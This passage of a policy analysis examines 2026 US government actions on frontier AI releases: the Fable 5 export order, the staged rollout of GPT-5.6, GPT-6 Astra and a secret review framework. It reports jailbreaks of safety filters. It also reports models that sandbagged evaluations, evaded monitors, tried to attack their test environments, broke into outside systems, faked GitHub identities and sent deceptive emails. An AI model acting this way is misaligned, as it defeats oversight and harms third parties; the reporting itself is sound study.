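Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

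Another developer could make all the same promises and still not know whether it could keep its model on sale. The three commitments in the letter describe good conduct but set no level of ability or safeguard strength that a model must meet. The only specific figure, 99 percent, refers to one technique used against one model. If testers got a rival's model to find flaws that any public model can find, neither Lutnick's list nor Anthropic's promises specifies whether the rival would have to block 99 percent of such attempts before resuming sales.

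Early government testing is probably useful, and it is the easiest commitment to extend to other companies. But Anthropic worked with the government to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this did not prevent the shutdown. More access would help only if testers also told the developer what result would be acceptable.

Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks comes closer to a standard. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google want to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because much weaker models could do the same things. But the scale was still a draft, and Anthropic had not proposed a score at which a government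 should step in. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in how jailbreaks are graded, because it had just lost its best product over one.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm was not neutral, having represented a customer suing over the directive, but the passages it quotes from the letter support its point about criteria.

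### Could Anthropic have foreseen the order?

Anthropic could not have predicted the withdrawal order from Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, which made review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The hacking benchmark was not ready, so Anthropic had no official threshold to compare its model with. The benchmark was also supposed to measure what a model can do, while the June 12 dispute was about whether users could get past the model's safeguards.

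Administration officials nevertheless told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. They may have meant the spirit of the order, which allowed for up to 30 days of government access, since Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale seven days after it was issued. A very cautious company might have waited, but 30 days was a maximum in a program that did not exist yet, and Anthropic had told officials its plans.

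If the White House is right that it threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, Anthropic had other warnings and would have known that officials were willing to use this power. But the threat concerned a foreign organization's access to Mythos. It did not indicate how the government would react to a narrow jailbreak of a public model whose safeguards the government's own testers had examined.

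The timing was just as unpredictable. Anthropic could not have learned from anything published before June 12 that it might get 90 minutes to withdraw a product, or that restoring it would take 18 days.

After the models went offline, officials announced something closer to a rule. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July, Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer can therefore predict that skipping the voluntary review is dangerous. It still can't predict the result of the review, because the official defined the threshold by naming a model instead of a score and did not specify which of the model's abilities count.

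### Did the government leave comparable models alone?

GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. It had passed an average of 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, while Mythos Preview had passed 68.6 percent of the same tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. An official who relied on these results would have had trouble explaining why only one of the two companies' models needed a license.

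The administration answered that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Some evidence also supports that claim, since AISI's results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview had clearly beaten GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. If the government meant to control the most capable model on the market, its choice was correct.

But the public had access to Fable 5, not Mythos 5, so the fair comparison is between what a determined user could get from Fable 5 and from GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak of Fable 5 produced nothing that GPT-5.5 would not do anyway. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. The administration reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other companies' models.

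Whether the government was inconsistent therefore depends on what it was regulating. Restricting only Anthropic was defensible if officials were concerned about the capabilities that the safeguards blocked, but hard to defend if they were concerned about those that the jailbreak had actually unlocked. Officials cited both concerns without saying which mattered more. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was no longer the only company affected, although Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties.

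### The charge that the government singled out Anthropic

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

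Some officials made it easy to connect the two disputes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The previous October, Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it. Officials talked about the company's manner almost as much as about the model. One told Axios, "They screwed us." *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns about Fable 5. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be the solution.

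A White House official denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order, and several facts fit that denial. The complaint came from Amazon, which had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and no reason to want it punished. The White House had led the effort to repair relations after the Pentagon fight and had approved the list of 111 organizations. It also lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be odd if it had wanted to destroy the company. *The Anthropic episode*, an article published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, suggests instead that officials wanted to intervene over safety and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available.

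That seems the more likely explanation for the directive's form, including its strange focus on nationality. Officials might still have given a company they liked another week to fix the problem. By their own description, they acted partly because Anthropic seemed dismissive. "Had Anthropic taken it seriously", a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios, the shutdown "would have never happened". So even if nobody wanted revenge, two developers with the same model and the same jailbreak could get different decisions because one was more polite to officials.

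### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore left open whether Commerce can treat the use of a model as an export, and the government can still argue this against the next developer.

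On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the Commerce Department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and who in the administration would decide when access could return (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that the directive had not gone through an interagency review, and that "is informed" letters did not need one.

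In August, after the controls had ended, senators were still asking what policy was behind them. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, gave the administration 30 days to explain its current approach in an unclassified response. It also called for a public framework in law that would let companies and their customers "understand the rules of the road".

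## GPT-5.6: access approved customer by customer

Two weeks after its order against Anthropic, the administration intervened with a second developer, this time before the model was on sale. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra (cheaper), and Luna (the cheapest). At the government's request, only about 20 companies could use them at first, and the public got access on July 9. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

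### Who asked, and why

Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, requested a limited rollout while the administration built its framework for testing new models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Techopedia describes a call, possibly the same one, in which Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval.

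A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted adequate safeguards on any model that capable. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) adds that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could get the model. They were reportedly worried about attacks on critical public and military infrastructure. These are sensible reasons to examine a model before release, but they don't establish what finding would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market.

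OpenAI was about as well placed as any developer to foresee the restrictions, because it had been previewing the model to the government for a month and Altman had met White House officials in early June. But according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to allow only about 20. Executive Order 14409 would ask for roughly the same preview period for a covered frontier model, though OpenAI may have given officials less than full access during its previews.

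### The preview

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of customers. According to The Information, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that OpenAI had told the government who was taking part. Officials had not published any criteria, so a security company that was left out could not tell what it lacked. Exclusion mattered more for such companies because, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organizations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

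The restriction covered all three versions, but "Mythos-like" does not describe Luna well. Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking puzzles, and everyone could still buy GPT-5.5 the week Luna was restricted. Luna's safeguards also included an updated version of GPT-5.5's filters. Officials may have found it simpler to make one decision for the whole family, but Luna's abilities did not justify holding it back.

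### What the hacking tests found

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI rated all three versions High and none of them Critical.

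The main evidence against a Critical rating came from OpenAI's VulnLMP test, in which Sol searched widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time with a large computing budget. Separate checking tools had to confirm any success, and a crash counted only as a lead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), Sol found credible flaws and built some of the components of an exploit. In one case it gained some control over a program that GPT-5.5 had only crashed. But it never produced a complete working exploit. It was weakest at judging which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

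Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5. Irregular, an AI security company, rated it equal or slightly stronger. On Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. The UK's AISI found a larger difference. Sol completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. OpenAI published AISI's hacking results only in July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so outsiders trying to judge the restriction in June did not have them.

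The comparison with Mythos rests mostly on ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which GPT-5.5 had earned about half as many points as Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on this test while generating about a third as much text. That supports the government's description of Sol, at least for writing exploits, the ability that had most worried Anthropic's researchers. Irregular's results, however, suggest that Sol is much closer to GPT-5.5, which the government had left alone.

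### Below the threshold and still held back

OpenAI's rating and the government's description of Sol can both be right. OpenAI compared Sol with a written description of an extremely capable attacker, while officials compared it with the strongest hacking model they knew. A model can match that one and still be unable to break into well-defended systems without help. OpenAI also set the Critical threshold itself, and the government never agreed to treat every model below it as safe to sell.

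Whether a model rated High is ready for release depends on its safeguards, as it did with GPT-5.4. Officials may reasonably want to check those safeguards themselves.

A result just below a threshold is also less reassuring than it looks, because testers can't try everything. OpenAI acknowledged in June that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". It gave that uncertainty as one reason for its phased release, so the government's request was not the only reason. By August, OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security work, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have chained them to escape the browser's sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated this version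 below Critical too. That rating may well be correct, since the definition of Critical requires a model to work without people and OpenAI's researchers were involved. But extra training and expert users had brought the model family closer to the kind of result that was missing in June.

### How the general release was cleared

CAISI did the additional testing during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and they stayed there to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. Little else is known about the tests. OpenAI's July system card includes hacking test results from two outside testers, Irregular and AISI, but none from CAISI, so other developers can't use it to learn what result was good enough.

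A source confirmed to Axios on July 7 that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI announced the public launch late that night and began widening the preview to customers around the world. Altman had told staff he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, and it came after 13 days. OpenAI could therefore predict the timing fairly well once the preview had begun, partly because officials had said they supported a broad release if the extra tests raised no concerns.

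It could not have predicted all of the terms. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). One of them may have been stricter filtering. The introduction to the July system card adds that OpenAI was taking a more conservative approach, and that Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The June version did not include this.

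### A request or a requirement?

A White House official disputed that the administration had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This matches the disclaimer in the executive order but is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to approve the model, or with a customer list that went to the government for review. OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary, but it decided to cooperate two weeks after Commerce had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, when few companies would have treated the request as optional.

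OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It went along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted to help the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models. After the launch, Altman sounded more content, telling CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next release to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process.

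This experience gives OpenAI an advantage over a rival that has never been through the process. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the arrangement to date as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics worry that without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could favor some companies over others. The two June cases are the first chance to check for such favoritism.

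### GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Export license requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | A request that OpenAI accepted |
| Notice | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, three days after launch | At least two days, before launch |
| Who kept access | No customers at first; about 100 US organizations could use Mythos 5 from June 26 | About 20 approved companies from the first day |
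| Evidence requested | After the order, a review of Amazon's report and CAISI tests of the old and new safeguards | Further CAISI testing, with OpenAI's experts on hand |
| Time to clearance | 18 days | 11 days from the start of the preview, with public release two days later |
| Terms | Three commitments in Lutnick's letter, and a right to reimpose controls | "Many changes" that Altman did not describe |

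Much of the difference in notice and access comes from timing. Fable 5 already had users when Amazon reported its jailbreak, so an official who thought the danger was serious had a reason to act within hours. No customer was relying on GPT-5.6 yet, so a delay did not interrupt anyone's access. However, Anthropic had told officials its launch date in advance, so they could have asked for a limited preview of Fable 5 before June 9, as they later did with OpenAI.

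The government may have ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI because the two companies behaved differently. It does not need an order when a company agrees to a request, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But the government also restricted Anthropic's users by nationality, while it asked OpenAI to limit access to approved customers. If Commerce feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain a powerful hacking model, that fear applied to Sol as well, and nothing known about the two models explains why nationality should matter so much more for one of them.

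The customer lists are also difficult to explain by the models' abilities. On June 26, the day OpenAI began its preview with about 20 companies, Lutnick let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and was probably at least as good at hacking as Sol. Perhaps officials knew more about Anthropic's partners, many of which they had reviewed months earlier. That would be a reasonable basis for a longer list, but it is unrelated to what the models can do.

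Of the differences between the two models, their records against jailbreaks are the hardest to reconcile with the government's actions. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 after a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic had still heard of no universal one when the controls ended. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking with GPT-5.6 in every round of testing it had done by launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods AISI had reported, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale even though AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

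Unlike a real attacker, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the AI model that screened conversations and see immediately which of their requests the filters had flagged. OpenAI's own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, found a universal jailbreak that worked on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack worked on none. Officials may also have become more realistic about jailbreaks after their talks with Anthropic. Still, if the July decision on GPT-5.6 was right, a narrow jailbreak was a weak reason to take Fable 5 away from every user in June.

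## The unpublished US framework and the models released under it

Officials were still working out how to review a model when they cleared GPT-5.6 in July. The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework for reviewing models under Executive Order 14409 had been ready by its August 1 deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a government review. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at its highest level of hacking ability.

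### What is known about the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. On August 4, White House staff met a larger group of companies that included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while everyone else had to rely on press reports.

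The fullest description of the framework comes from people who spoke to Axios about the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Closed-source here means that the developer keeps the model's weights private and sells access to it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The framework reportedly does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks.

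The executive order had tied coverage to a classified hacking benchmark. "National security risk" may mean a score above the benchmark's threshold, in which case a definition exists but few people can see it. The term may also be broader and include help with biological weapons, which the benchmark does not measure. A developer whose model is mediocre at hacking but excellent at laboratory work would need to know which meaning applies.

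"State-of-the-art" is harder to apply because it compares a model with its rivals, not with a fixed level of ability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes this point about frontier models in general, calling the term a moving benchmark. Suppose Aster builds the first model to solve 65 of the 100 hacking tasks, and the government reviews it. Nine months later Birch finishes a model that also solves 65, but by then the best model solves 90. Birch's model skips the review because it is not state-of-the-art, although it is as capable as Aster's was.

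That result has some merit. Birch's model adds less danger because defenders have had nine months to fix flaws using Aster's model, and attackers can probably get the same help elsewhere. But someone still has to decide how far behind the leader a model must be before it no longer counts as "state-of-the-art", and a company in second or third place can't work that out from the term alone.

During the review of up to 30 days, the company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log in detail who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Nolan points out that these rules would cover internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier governance proposals did not. They could also make it harder for engineers to keep improving the safeguards while officials are testing them.

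Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers' findings are then more relevant because they see roughly what the public will get, but a developer that hears about a problem in the last month has little time to fix it. The order lets developers ask early whether a model is covered, but this helps with planning only if officials are willing to answer before the model is nearly finished.

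Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge. A mixed group may notice more, but its standard for an acceptable result might change if its members change from one model to the next. The published accounts do not describe a score, a level of safeguard strength or any other finding that would determine whether a model is ready.

### The exemption for open models

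Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, modify and run them. The framework does not cover these open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

Participants discussed open models at the August 4 meetings, which Nvidia staff attended, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, had met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before. These meetings do not establish that Huang asked for the exemption, and there are practical reasons for it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for a month of testing by US intelligence agencies.

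These reasons explain why the government would not restrict an open model after its release, but they are much weaker reasons not to examine an American one beforehand. OpenAI could keep patching GPT-5.6's filters after AISI found jailbreaks, because every request passes through OpenAI's servers. The developer of an open model cannot do this, because users can remove its refusals and run it without any filter. Under the framework, the release of a closed model with strong safeguards could be delayed 30 days, while an open model of equal ability, whose safeguards any competent user can remove, could be released immediately.

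The exemption matters more if open models are capable enough that they would otherwise be covered. Nolan describes open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier, and as the models that worry Washington most. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 is one of the models that found the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5.

The exemption may not favor the companies it covers. Developers trying to catch up with the leaders avoid a delay, which is a large advantage in a fast-moving market. But some open-model companies fear that customers will prefer closed models because they think the government has approved them. Companies that work with open weights also told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did.

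### The fight over publication

The executive order did not classify the framework itself, and many observers had expected the White House to publish it. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed requests with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it, and the identities of participating companies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse where AI companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

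By the end of the month, only the Office of the National Cyber Director had responded to the substance of the request, and it said it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group argued that waiting for an ordinary judgment would defeat the purpose, because each model that goes through the review is subject to rules that nobody can examine in time. It attached statements from people who said they were making decisions without seeing the rules, including Tom Chavez, a startup investor (*Declaration of Tom Chavez*, 2026), and Arthur E. Rothrock, chief executive of Legion LegalTech, the company that had sued over the Fable 5 order (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026).

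The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was surprised by the speed but thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

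The refusal came in a letter on October 30, along with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records with a total of 60 pages, every one of them withheld in full:

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
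| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified. The letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

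Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. The protection for deliberation usually applies to discussion before a decision, so it would be a poor reason to withhold a finished policy that officials had already reviewed with the companies it applies to. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions in the documents it reviewed by November 6.

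The index describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. Early access therefore seems to require permission, although the White House's claim in July that companies need none may be true of general releases. The government also says it took the partner names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials decide which ones to accept.

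The first message came the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were approving partners well before the framework existed. The last came two weeks after OpenAI released Astra. The letter does not say which models the framework covers or which companies take part.

### GPT-6 Astra: over the highest threshold and on sale

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking. Astra completed several working exploits against well-defended software. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed none, so it missed the threshold in June. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

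Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which Mythos Preview had scored 69 percent. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI ran these tests with the access it gives to vetted defenders, so the scores measure what the model can do rather than what ordinary customers get.

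Two days later, OpenAI put Astra on sale. OpenAI's policy doesn't use "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release." The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model at the High level once its safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

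In Kaplow's terms, the Critical threshold is fairly close to a rule, because OpenAI wrote down what a model must be able to do to reach it before testing Astra. The requirement that safeguards be sufficient is a standard, because OpenAI decided what counted as sufficient when it applied the requirement. Someone who knew all of Astra's hacking scores could have predicted that OpenAI would label the model Critical, but not that it would release it.

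OpenAI based the release of Astra mainly on improvements over Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of requests and extended its monitoring across conversations. It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first, and planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

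A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would give little protection by itself. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker also has to get past separate filters and avoid losing the account, so the actual risk should be lower. OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low.

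Its other concern was that Astra might do harm without a malicious user. AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. It then gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

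OpenAI's case is weakest on monitoring. One of its safeguards reads the model's written reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI replied that these results mostly came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall. This reply is reasonable, but it relies more heavily on the alignment tests, which are less reassuring when a model can hide what it is doing.

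OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### The government's review of Astra

The Trump administration reviewed Astra before its release. Altman called the review a "productive process" in an onstage interview with Lutnick at a G20 meeting on September 2, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither OpenAI's September 1 announcement nor its release-day safety overview mentions the review, so other developers can't learn from them how long it took, what the reviewers tested, or whether the reviewers had anything to do with the limits on hacking work.

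Astra went on sale 30 days after the August 4 meeting, which left just enough time for a full review under the new framework. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It had told Axios in August that the model might reach the Critical level and that it was slowing the release to add safeguards. On September 1, it still declined to give a release date (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

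Astra seems to have been treated more leniently than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had rated below Critical but could at first offer to only about 20 companies. OpenAI released Astra much more widely despite its Critical rating. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the release began with businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities first, but OpenAI already described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

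Anyone predicting the government's decisions from hacking scores alone would have expected the opposite. Stronger safeguards may explain some of the difference. Officials also finished their review before the launch this time, whereas with GPT-5.6 they did much of the testing during the preview. If the earlier review explains the difference, the framework has made the process more orderly, and Altman was right in July to expect the next release to go more smoothly. The government did not publish its reasons in either case, which makes it harder to tell.

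### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back by its developer

At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had also shown more deception.

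OpenAI therefore sold a model that had crossed its highest hacking threshold and, less than four weeks later, withheld a newer one for a reason unrelated to any hacking threshold. Both decisions fit the requirements in its September 1 announcement, which said that a model with Astra's abilities needs protection against both malicious users and its own unauthorized actions, and must meet a "very high standard" of alignment. OpenAI judged that Astra met both requirements but that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the alignment standard.

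By then, models had already gone beyond the scope of their tests. Nolan reported in August that Meta was the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. AISI had also recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its own hacking evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to the maintainers of real projects. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important filters, but it had not asked them to take these actions. A model that can break into hardened systems and sometimes ignores the limits of its task is an obvious candidate for delayed release.

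OpenAI's threshold is less clear. OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's results on its alignment tests but no minimum score, so an outsider could not have calculated whether the model would pass. OpenAI also said it had tightened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident. Sol, with its 56 percent rate of attempted cheating, had gone on general sale in July but might well have failed in September. Raising thresholds after a serious incident, and for more capable models, is sensible, but it means the date of a decision can matter as much as the model's behavior.

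The decision counts in OpenAI's favor in one respect, because withholding a finished product is expensive and a company that only wanted to look careful could have done so more cheaply. The decision also suggests that a government benchmark for hacking would miss some of the reasons a model may be unfit for release. GPT-6.1 Astra could have received the same hacking score as its predecessor and still have been more dangerous.

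### Is the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer that knows them can train a model to do well or badly, which makes the score a poor measure of the model's real ability. This can also happen by accident, which is why OpenAI did not rely on Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The government's hacking tests may also draw on classified knowledge of how adversaries attack.

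A secret threshold is harder to defend as a protection against gaming. A developer that knew the line was at 60 tasks might stop its testing effort, or even its training, at 59. But the order allows officials to share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", and the companies with the most to gain from gaming it are those whose models are close to the line. Keeping the threshold from everyone else does nothing to stop those companies from gaming it, and mainly prevents outsiders from noticing if they do.

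Keeping the procedure secret protects even less. The government could publish its definition of "state-of-the-art", the rules for employee access and the criteria for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions. It has good reason to withhold the partners' names, though not the criteria, because the names come from customer lists and a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest foreign spies.

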